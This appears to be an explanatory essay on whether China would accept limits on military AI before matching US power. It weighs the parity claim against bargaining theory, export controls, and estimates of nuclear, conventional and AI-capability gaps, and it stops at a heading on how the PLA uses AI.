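# Would China negotiate limits on military AI before it matches the United States?

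## What is the claim, and what would count as limits and as parity?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. Militaries use it to sort intelligence, suggest targets, advise commanders and steer uncrewed vehicles. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) describes both governments' worry about the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

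American analysts disagree about whether such meetings can produce an agreement that restrains either side's forces. One view, the parity claim, is that China will not negotiate real limits on AI until its military power equals that of the United States. Its proponents argue that as long as China trails, it will treat any limit as a way to keep it behind. Chinese leaders do not publish their deliberations, so anyone testing the claim has to infer their intentions from evidence such as the treaties they sign and the officials they send to talks.

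### Two versions, three policies

Chris McGuire comes close to the parity claim in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute. He argues that an effective agreement on AI safety is unattainable "so long as China believes it has a chance of catching up" and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word.

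That condition differs a little from parity, because McGuire thinks China might also agree to a deal if it lost hope of catching up. He wants Washington to tighten its export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, until the American lead in AI grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then find it worth accepting a deal that put even modest constraints on American models. A deal could therefore come when China is further behind than it is today, which the plain parity claim rules out.

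The claim also has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, China will talk, and may even sign things, but will accept nothing that slows its catching up. McGuire's view fits this version, since he calls the 2024 understanding that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons a sensible step. In the strong version, China will accept no limits until it is equal, or until it is ahead. Fu Cong, then head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, said something similar about nuclear weapons in July 2020. BusinessMirror's *China calls U.S. invite to nuclear arms talks a ploy* (2020) quotes him as saying that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to the Chinese level. He added that he knew this would not happen, so he may have been setting a condition or politely refusing.

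A single clear case of China accepting a limit on military AI while it was behind the United States would refute the strong version, even if China gave up little by doing so. The weak version would be refuted only if the limit set China back in its competition with the United States.

American policy depends on the answer. If the claim is false, Washington loses time by waiting and should offer talks now. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler take this position in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They want measures that prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". If the weak version is true, there is a stronger case for McGuire's approach, which is to keep any dialogue narrow and widen the American lead first.

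The remaining policy is to expect nothing from negotiation. Michaela Dodge and Hochberg (2026) defend it in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. They expect agreed limits to slow the United States, where courts enforce treaties, while Beijing cheats. In their view, a Chinese signature would prove very little, and only a record of compliance could count as evidence. Like McGuire, they favor strict export controls, but they start from nearly the opposite view of what a weaker China wants.

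### Five steps of commitment

Limits are commitments that restrict what a state may build, deploy or do. Much of what governments announce after a summit does not restrict them in this way, so it helps to rank possible commitments by how restrictive they are.

Talks do not take any military AI capability away from either country. The current example is the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

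The next category is confidence-building measures, which Lonergan defines as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, meant to prevent accidental escalation. The September summit also produced one of these, a channel for reporting AI incidents. She points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain AI development on either side, and that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement.

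A rule on use goes further, forbidding a state to do certain things with a technology it remains free to build. The standard example is the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that a human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi may have agreed on a wider rule in Shenzhen. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", but the Chinese state news agency reports Xi calling only for AI to remain under human control.

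Limits on weapons cap or ban the weapons themselves. The usual model is New START, the US-Russian treaty on nuclear forces. For military AI, the equivalent would be a ban on building autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Such a ban differs in practice from a rule on use. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, notes in CSIS's 2022 paper *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that China's papers to the United Nations in 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

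Limits on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have the broadest effect, because companies, scientists and armies use the same models. Such limits exist only as proposals. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The essay also urged Washington to keep its chip restrictions. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", according to Boston 25 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. Trump also rejected the idea, and said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chinese diplomats had themselves suggested a "pause" in AI development, according to *MAD problem* (2026), an article in *The Economist*.

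Some proposals fit more than one of these categories, and model testing is the hardest to classify. Discussions between officials about how to test a model before release, which Bessent has put on the agenda, count as talk. An agreement to use the same tests would build some confidence. A promise not to release any model that fails them would be a severe limit on frontier AI.

A state does not have to accept less demanding measures before more demanding ones. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, divides arms control into limits on capabilities and measures that reduce risk. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, observes that China has long been reluctant to adopt nuclear risk-reduction measures, although notifying others of a missile launch does not require a country to give up any missiles.

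The parity claim can be false for talks, confidence-building measures and rules on use, but true for limits on weapons and frontier AI. China can join a dialogue, answer a hotline and keep a human in charge of nuclear launch while closing the gap with the United States as fast as before. A cap on warheads, or on the computing power used to train a model, could freeze that gap. An analyst who says China is willing to negotiate and one who says it refuses limits can therefore both be right.

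Much of the disagreement between McGuire and the two CNAS authors, Stokes and Remler, is about the middle of this range. McGuire suspects that nuclear launch is "a class of one", the only military use of AI that both countries would give up. Stokes and Remler hope the discussion can extend to conventional weapons and eventually lead to common norms for them.

### Parity in what?

Parity means rough equality of power, and people who invoke it often leave out the kind of power. At least four are in play.

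Nuclear parity is the kind that Chinese officials raise themselves. In Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning calls it neither fair nor realistic to ask China to join "at this stage", since its forces are "not in the same league" as those of the United States and Russia. She does not say when it would become fair, and the condition need not be an equal number of warheads. Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike and hit back. An arsenal much smaller than the American one could meet that condition, so an outsider could easily confuse waiting for security with waiting for equality.

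Conventional parity is harder to define. China's official aim is for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to become a "world-class military", but this goal has no numerical target. Counting ships and aircraft also leaves out a lot, such as whether the services can fight together. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, argues that the PLA will not achieve joint operations until a new generation of commanders takes over. A country could also match American forces near its own coast long before it could match them worldwide.

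Analysts usually express the gap in frontier AI in time, but they disagree on its size. McGuire puts the U.S. lead at eight months, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months, and Trump claims it is at least a year. The parity claim would soon face a direct test if the shortest estimate is right, because China would already be nearly level, but not if the longest is right.

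The gap is much wider in computing power, the stock of chips on which companies train and run models, but its size again depends on the measure. McGuire expects China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has access to about one-seventh as much as the United States. The first figure counts only what China can make, while the second also includes foreign chips it can get.

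China could advance on some of these four and not others. It could match the United States in models while lagging in chips, or build enough warheads to feel secure while its navy remains untested. The claim is usually about military power as a whole, which no single measure captures. Chinese leaders' beliefs about the balance matter more than any outside measurement, because they would decide whether to negotiate based on those beliefs.

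### Who speaks for China

Chinese statements on military AI come from several institutions with unequal authority. The Communist Party leadership has the most, above all Xi, who is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission. Tong Zhao (2020), a scholar of nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that arms control experts in China are scattered and lack a strong voice, so it takes the top leadership's approval to get talks moving. Chatham House's *Who decides China's foreign policy?* (2021) also describes the Party's role as central, but finds that decisions often come out of a search for the broadest consensus among many bodies.

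The Central Military Commission commands the PLA, which belongs to the Party and not to the state. There is also a state commission of the same name, but the chain of command runs through the Party. South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military* recalls that Wen Jiabao, then premier and head of the government, once tried to send troops to help with rescue work, but they did not move until the commission gave the order the next day. After a long purge, only two of the commission's seven seats are filled, by Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his name investigating corrupt and disloyal officers, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. China's defence minister, who meets foreign counterparts, is not on the commission. Defense One (2024) noted that he was outside the chain of command then too.

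The foreign ministry handles arms control diplomacy and speaks for China at the United Nations, but it carries out policy that the Party makes. The Diplomat (2023) described a minister whom other officials outranked and did not always brief. That description is somewhat out of date because the current minister, Wang Yi, also sits on the Politburo, the Party's top governing body. His seat there does not give the ministry command over soldiers.

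The commerce ministry has a say because it handles China's response to American export controls on chips. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against a new round of controls, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. It has also defended Chinese laboratories against American accusations that they train their models on the outputs of American models. The two governments have discussed AI largely through economic channels. Before the September summit they made it part of the trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, neither of whom has military command.

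A foreign ministry statement may not bind the PLA, because the ministry belongs to the government and the PLA to the Party, and the two lines of authority meet only at the top. Allen's CSIS article describes an example from his time at the Pentagon. While Chinese diplomats were publicly calling for dialogue on military AI, the Pentagon twice asked the PLA to discuss it, and both times the PLA kept it off the agenda. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such a mismatch is a deliberate division of labour or a failure to coordinate. Carnegie Endowment (2011) called clear evidence of the PLA's role in foreign policy "elusive", and the SWP study still calls the PLA's decision-making opaque.

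A commitment that Xi gives in person therefore carries more weight than the same words from a spokeswoman, because he chairs the commission that would have to turn them into orders. Foreign governments would probably not see those orders. After the September summit, the foreign ministry announced a coming memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but PLA officers would have to answer the calls.

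## Why might a weaker power refuse limits, and when would it accept them?

Xi could commit China to limits on military AI if he wanted to. Whether the leader of a trailing country would want limits depends on what he expects to gain by waiting. Even the Americans most skeptical of Beijing disagree with one another about what that gain would be.

### What McGuire thinks Beijing fears

McGuire accepts that China and the United States share some dangers, such as a terrorist using an AI model to make a biological weapon. But he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about such misuse. As evidence, he cites the smuggling of American chips, the copying of American models through their outputs, and the 2024 dialogue on AI safety, where by his account the Chinese side complained about export controls.

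This evidence shows that China badly wants chips, but a government can want chips and still worry about accidents. Better evidence that China discounts the risk of accidents comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalls that Chinese officials found American talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract", because they were less focused on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can).

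That attitude may be changing. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an anonymous American official as saying that this matched private thinking inside Xi's government. One article and an American official's remark are thin evidence, but Beijing would be least likely to treat an AI accident as secondary if it threatened Party rule.

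McGuire's second premise is that Beijing sees limits as a way to keep the gap from closing. He expects it to treat any cap on its AI as a form of arms control, which PLA strategists have called a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Sullivan likewise says that the Chinese naturally see an American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Some Chinese commentators responded this way to Amodei's call for a slowdown. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's digest of a Chinese newspaper report, cites the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who describes the call as a way to stop competitors from narrowing the technological divide. Commentators in state media do not make policy, but Amodei's support for chip controls gives Ma some basis for attributing this motive to him.

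The last premise, McGuire argues, is that Chinese leaders have never had a scare comparable to that of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He writes that the two countries' nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance until then, and that nine months later they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

This premise is hard to reconcile with the others. If a scare can bring rivals to an agreement, the balance of power is not the only thing that matters, and a trailing China might accept limits after a bad enough accident. McGuire lists an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis as one of three things that could change Beijing's mind, but he refuses to stake American policy on a disaster. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, thought smaller shocks might already be having some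 effect. Before the September dialogue, it pointed to recent incidents with rogue AI and to signs of an opening, which it urged the US government to test.

### Deals between equals, or after a defeat

McGuire made his case more generally in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 24 September 2026. He argues that no agreement between states of unequal strength to limit a strategically critical technology has ever cost the leader its overall advantage. He also argues that no such agreement has ever restrained the weaker state before it had concluded that it had lost the race.

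McGuire's evidence comes from the Cold War and its aftermath. Three treaties, SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010), set the same limits for Washington and Moscow on the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. SALT I (1972) froze missile numbers while the Soviet Union was ahead, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. He counts all four as deals between equals.

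McGuire's example of a deal after a defeat is the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not limit the sea-launched and air-launched missiles in which the Americans led. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

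All of these cases come from one rivalry, so they are a narrow basis for a rule about China, and some fit the rule only loosely. McGuire says both sides accepted the test bans of 1963 and 1974 because they had already run a great many tests and collected the data. He says the United States accepted a cap on missile defenses in 1972, despite its better technology, partly because it expected the Soviets to overwhelm any shield with cheap missiles. In these cases, states gave up things that were no longer worth much to them. A country can do that without parity, so China could do it today.

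In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Sebastian Mallaby suggested to his colleague McGuire that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be a model for AI in two or three years. Most of the treaty's members accepted a permanently inferior position, though few of them had been racing the nuclear powers.

If McGuire's rule is right, a deal is possible once China matches the United States or gives up trying to, and his plan to widen the American lead is meant to make China give up. He thinks China would then also be more likely to keep its word, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating.

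The remedy depends on export controls widening the gap. Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 because they seemed likely to create a large American lead, but by 2026 he was arguing that they had failed, as he discusses in an interview with The Wire China. McGuire blames loopholes, such as renting American chips through the cloud. Washington moved to close the cloud loophole in November, hours before Trump and Bessent left for the Shenzhen summit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent had pushed for the rule for months against more cautious advisers, and then went to China to discuss AI safety. McGuire recommends a similar combination of pressure and talks, but this one came out of an argument within the administration, and the rule is too new to have changed the gap.

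Chinese leaders would also have to lose hope of catching up, and that is hard to observe. Remler, the CNAS author, took part in the 2024 talks as a State Department official. He told the Los Angeles Times that some heads of leading Chinese AI laboratories, which are short of computing power, have said they may never catch up with American competitors. But the government would be the one negotiating, and McGuire says it still believes it can take the lead.

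### The opposite claim, and a stronger one

Dodge and Hochberg, writing in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, think Beijing wants AI arms control now to slow the United States. They expect that the United States would obey a treaty while China cheated. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as part of this plan, because a country close behind benefits from rules that delay the leader and spread its technology.

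Their evidence for the cheating is indirect. They cite China's record in trade, where they say Beijing takes the benefits of agreements and evades the obligations, but their examples of broken arms treaties are German and Soviet. They also assume that American law would enforce the agreement. It would not enforce a joint statement by two presidents, so the argument applies much better to a treaty than to an understanding like the one of 2024.

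McGuire and the pair Dodge and Hochberg expect different behavior from a China that is behind but hopes to catch up. If McGuire is right, China will stall on binding limits and try to talk about chips instead. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, it will propose limits itself, especially on the most advanced models, and then resist inspection. On their account, China's interest in limits should fade as it catches up, because it has less to gain from slowing a rival it has nearly caught, whereas McGuire sees parity as one of the two points at which a deal becomes possible.

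There is some evidence for each view so far. The Chinese diplomats' suggestion of a pause fits Dodge and Hochberg's view, and the foreign ministry's complaint of fearmongering fits McGuire's.

McGuire says that any agreement today would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. China would then give up very little by signing, and the agreement might slow the United States, so his position leaves it unclear why Beijing would refuse. Perhaps Chinese leaders are less sure than he is that they could cheat without being caught, or they doubt that Washington would comply.

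The strongest version of the parity claim appears in *AI Safety in China*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of AI. A contributor who uses the name Lao Mein argues there that China would accept a treaty restricting AI only if it had "not just Chinese parity, but Chinese superiority". Lao Mein reasons that after the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated China, the country will not accept second place in a technology that could change the world. Lao Mein adds that Washington might even have to coerce Taiwan into reunification to get China's signature.

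The post offers little evidence for its opinion, and its author concedes that Beijing is hard to predict and might agree to AI disarmament within six months. One reader replied that there is no evidence that China wants superiority at any cost, and that the real obstacle is Beijing's belief that American technology restrictions are meant to hold it back. A slowdown that verifiably bound the United States too could address that concern. Another reader thought the Party might welcome a worldwide halt to AI because it expects to win the wider competition if nobody has advanced AI.

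Agreement would also be nearly impossible if China insisted on being ahead before it negotiated. The United States would then be the trailing power, and if it reasoned the same way, it would refuse too.

### Bargaining while power shifts

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rivals may turn down bargains that would leave both of them better off. Because war is costly, he argues, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is what he calls a commitment problem. No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so neither side can count on the other once breaking a promise becomes profitable.

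A shift in power can keep a state from making a credible promise. A rising state may want to promise its rival good terms forever, so that the rival will not attack while it still has the advantage. But both sides know that the rising state will demand more in a few years, when it is able to. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to calm a Germany that feared Russian growth. In his view, the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

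Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the outcome depends on how large and how fast the shift is. In a simple version of his model, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases by Δ from one period to the next, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what the two sides are fighting over. If both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when:

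Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of what two states are fighting over, preventive war is worthwhile only if the rising state's chance of winning would otherwise jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough to justify it. Nuclear powers therefore have good reason to look for less destructive ways to stop a rival's rise, such as export controls.

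Both papers are about war, but much the same reasoning applies to arms control. A treaty signed now reflects the current balance of power, so a state that expects to be stronger in five years can hold out for better terms. If it signs anyway, its rival will doubt that it will still comply once it is stronger. McGuire's two complaints, that China won't sign and that it wouldn't comply, follow from this. Any rising state would have the same incentives, so neither complaint requires Chinese leaders to be unusually deceitful.

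In Fearon's theory, a rising state may also limit its own strength, or allow its rival compensating gains, to avoid being attacked. If Beijing came to fear drastic American action before China caught up, it might accept limits for the same reason.

China may not be the rising state, however. Some researchers expect that the first company whose AI can train its own successors will pull so far ahead that competitors never catch up. If that company is American, China's position is about to get much worse, and China would gain from limits agreed beforehand. McGuire is in effect proposing to convince Beijing that it is in this position. But a declining state in Fearon's model may decide to attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to AI far beyond human ability and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in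 the period before one state develops it.

Both governments may also believe that waiting will strengthen their position. Fearon notes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50 percent, so the two estimates added up to more than 100 percent. If Washington expects its lead to grow and Beijing expects to close the gap, neither will want a freeze. American leaders have been at least as blunt about this as Chinese ones. Trump has refused to slow down, and Sputnik cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China.

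### An illustrative example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations compare. Two states divide benefits worth 100 a year, and the weaker one gets 30. A freeze would keep it at 30. Without a freeze, it spends 4 a year on the arms race, which leaves it with 26. After five years it catches up, and from then on it gets 50 a year and still spends 4, which leaves it with 46. It values each year's benefits at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

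The freeze is then worth 300 to the weaker state. Waiting is worth 378, of which about 106 comes from the first five years and 272 from all the years after. With these numbers, the weaker state would refuse the freeze even if catching up took fifteen years.

Doubt about catching up can change the decision. A state that never catches up gets 26 a year forever, which is worth 260. A state that is unsure whether it will catch up prefers the freeze if it puts its chances below about 34 percent. McGuire hopes to push Beijing's estimate of its own chances below a threshold like this.

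The risk of disaster can also change the choice. Suppose that catching up is certain, but that each year without a freeze ends with a 5 percent risk of losing everything from then on, through an AI accident or an accidental war. Waiting is then worth about 242, which makes the freeze the better choice. The break-even point is a risk of about 2.4 percent a year. Beijing's view of AI accidents therefore matters, because a government that put the risk at 1 percent would keep racing.

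| The weaker state's expectation | Value of waiting | Value of a freeze | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to catch up in five years | 378 | 300 | Wait |
| Even chance of catching up | 319 | 300 | Wait |
| No chance of catching up | 260 | 300 | Freeze |
| Certain to catch up, with a 5% yearly risk of losing everything | 242 | 300 | Freeze |

Leaving the risk of disaster aside, the stronger state would prefer the freeze, which is worth 700 to it, to an open race, which is worth only about 542. It could offer the weaker state 40 a year instead of 30, and both would still do better than by racing. But the weaker state would have to trust the stronger one to keep paying, and the stronger one would have to trust the weaker one not to resume the race. Payment in advanced chips would also help the weaker state catch up. McGuire rejects looser export controls for a similar reason.

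A hotline is different because it doesn't change the balance of power. If it cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 5 percent to 4 percent, the value of waiting rises from 242 to 262 for a state that is sure to catch up, and from 179 to 191 for one that never will. A hotline that works therefore benefits a state at any balance of power, so a weaker state has no reason to put it off until parity. Wu describes China's long reluctance to adopt nuclear risk-reduction measures, which must have some cause that this example leaves out.

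### Four explanations and their predictions

These arguments yield four explanations of what China is doing, and each predicts something different about its conduct.

| Explanation | What China does while it trails | What it does if the gap widens | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits for parity | Refuses all limits, even cheap ones | Still refuses | China accepts a real limit while behind |
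| It would deal if hopelessly behind | Refuses serious limits as long as it hopes to catch up | Becomes willing as its leaders lose hope | Its leaders give up on catching up and still refuse |
| It accepts whatever leaves it free to catch up | Accepts hotlines and some rules on use, but refuses caps on chips or models | Much the same | It accepts a cap that slows it down, or refuses measures that cost it nothing |
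| It seeks limits to slow the leader | Proposes limits on frontier AI and resists inspection | Pushes harder for them | It turns down limits that would mainly slow the United States, or accepts strict inspection |

Some of these explanations can be true together. China could accept hotlines because it gives up nothing by doing so, and also call for a pause because a pause would slow American companies. Both would be consistent with Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion that China will join an AI agreement only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it.

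Public statements do little to distinguish the four. Fearon shows that in a bargain like this, an announcement reveals nothing if a state can make it without giving anything up, because the state will announce whatever gets it the best terms. A Chinese call for cooperation on AI could come from a worried government or from one that hopes to slow its rival. Even an admission of weakness can be a tactic. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins easier terms, as in the talks on its entry into the World Trade Organization. Choices that require a sacrifice, such as accepting inspectors or giving up a weapon that the PLA wants, are better evidence.

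The two motives hardest to tell apart are that China has lost hope of catching up and that it wants limits to slow the United States. With either motive, China would negotiate when far behind and might sign an agreement. McGuire expects China to comply out of fear if it has lost hope, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to cheat if it wants to slow the United States. Nobody can observe which of them is right until there is an agreement for China to keep or break.

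## How far is China from parity, and is parity its aim?

The parity claim is also a forecast, because it implies that China will negotiate once it has caught up. When it would catch up depends on what is being compared. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, but only about a sixth as many nuclear warheads. Estimates of how far its best AI models lag behind American ones range from two months to more than a year.

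### Nuclear weapons

The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, from December 2025, put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" of nuclear warheads at the end of 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030 (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives a newer figure of about 620. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, according to Federation of American Scientists figures cited by Breaking Defense (2025), and Russia has about 4,400, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

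China's nuclear build-up also seems to have slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Pentagon had been estimating about 100 new warheads a year. But SIPRI's estimate of China's stockpile rose by only about 20 during 2025. China would have to return to about 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 warheads in 2030. If it then added 100 a year, it would match today's American stockpile in 2057. At 200 a year, it would do so in 2043 or 2044.

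A shortage of plutonium may keep China from building warheads much faster. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, cite a 2023 assessment that China had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons. They think its stocks of nuclear material could support roughly 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, but that it would need new production to go far beyond this. Two new reactors on China's southeastern coast could, by some estimates, yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At the same amount of plutonium per warhead, that would be enough for a little over 100 warheads a year. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use only.

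Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks the official figures are much too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that China had enough nuclear material for 3,878 warheads, and a projection by the analyst Richard Fisher that it will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. To reach even 6,328, China would have to add about 600 warheads a year, about six times the rate the Pentagon reported before the slowdown.

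Schneider is more persuasive when he questions the slowdown. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, and he asks how it could do this while making fewer warheads. China may have built the warheads first. Kristensen and colleagues reach their figure of 620 only by including many warheads for missiles that the PLA is still fielding. Korda says his team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm the 100 loaded silos. Schneider blames Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis for the Pentagon's figure, but he has no direct evidence of either.

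American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon counted only a little over 200 in 2020. It then expected that number to double within a decade, but by its own estimate the doubling took about two years. A date for nuclear parity based on current trends could be wrong by decades.

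The date of parity also depends on whether one counts launchers or deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, and they think it had deployed at most 34. The United States and Russia each deploy more than 1,700, according to SIPRI figures in The News, which is about fifty times as many.

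### Conventional forces

The PLA's goals have dates but few numerical targets. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists three capabilities the PLA should have by 2027: "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic domains, and "strategic deterrence and control" of other countries in the region. The Pentagon concludes that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. China also aims to basically complete the PLA's modernisation by 2035, a goal mentioned in the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*, and to have a "world-class" military by 2049.

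Of these goals, "strategic counterbalance" is the closest to parity. But Kristensen and colleagues take it to mean offsetting a military disadvantage against the United States, which China could do without matching US forces.

China is already ahead in some kinds of missile. The Pentagon considers its hypersonic arsenal the best in the world, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). China has fielded the DF-27, a conventional missile with a range of up to 8,000 kilometres, which could reach Hawaii, Alaska and the northwestern United States. Arms control contributed to this lead, because the INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having certain ground-launched missiles while China, which was not a party, built the world's largest arsenal of them.

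At sea, China is further behind. Army Times (2025) reports that it has three aircraft carriers to America's 11, and that the Pentagon expects it to have nine by 2035. China may be spending enough to narrow such gaps. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a consultancy's estimate that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. This is one estimate for one year, and the United States has decades of earlier purchases. However, American forces have commitments around the world, while the PLA can concentrate on the waters near China. The Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland and seriously disrupt American operations in a regional war.

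Chinese leaders seem less sure of their forces than the missile counts suggest. James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that Beijing was not yet confident the PLA was ready for a large operation against Taiwan, especially if the United States intervened. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported his testimony in *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*. Corruption gives Beijing reason for doubt. Korda notes that the Pentagon linked corruption to faults such as malfunctioning missile silo lids.

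### AI models and computing power

Estimates of the gap in frontier AI differ partly because they measure different things. McGuire's estimate of eight months is a judgment about the two countries as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Many leading open models are Chinese, so this lag is a useful stand-in for China's, but it leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open models from other countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives an estimate of four to seven months that covers only cyber tasks.

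A country can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another, so these numbers need not agree. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes a gap look smaller than it is in practice. Companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before release, so a comparison of public models would understate the lead of whichever country is holding more back.

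A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. McGuire writes that AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, are doubling in capability every four months. If so, a lag of eight months is two doublings, and Chinese models have about a quarter of the capability of American ones. With a lag of two or three months, the Asia Society's figure, they would have 60 to 70 percent. With the lag of eighteen to twenty-four months that McGuire wants, they would have 2 to 4 percent. Capability is loosely defined, but the calculation shows why he considers an extra ten months so valuable.

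China is much further behind in computing power. The estimate that includes foreign chips puts it at one-seventh of the American amount, so China's computing power would have to double almost three more times than America's to catch up. McGuire's estimate of 2 percent counts only Chinese production, and would require between five and six more doublings. The American chip rules of November 2026 are meant to make catching up harder.

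Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips. They may be using their chips more efficiently, but McGuire thinks their access to American chips and models matters more. If he is right, Washington could slow these companies by restricting that access, and Chinese leaders would have reason to doubt that their position will last.

### How the PLA uses AI

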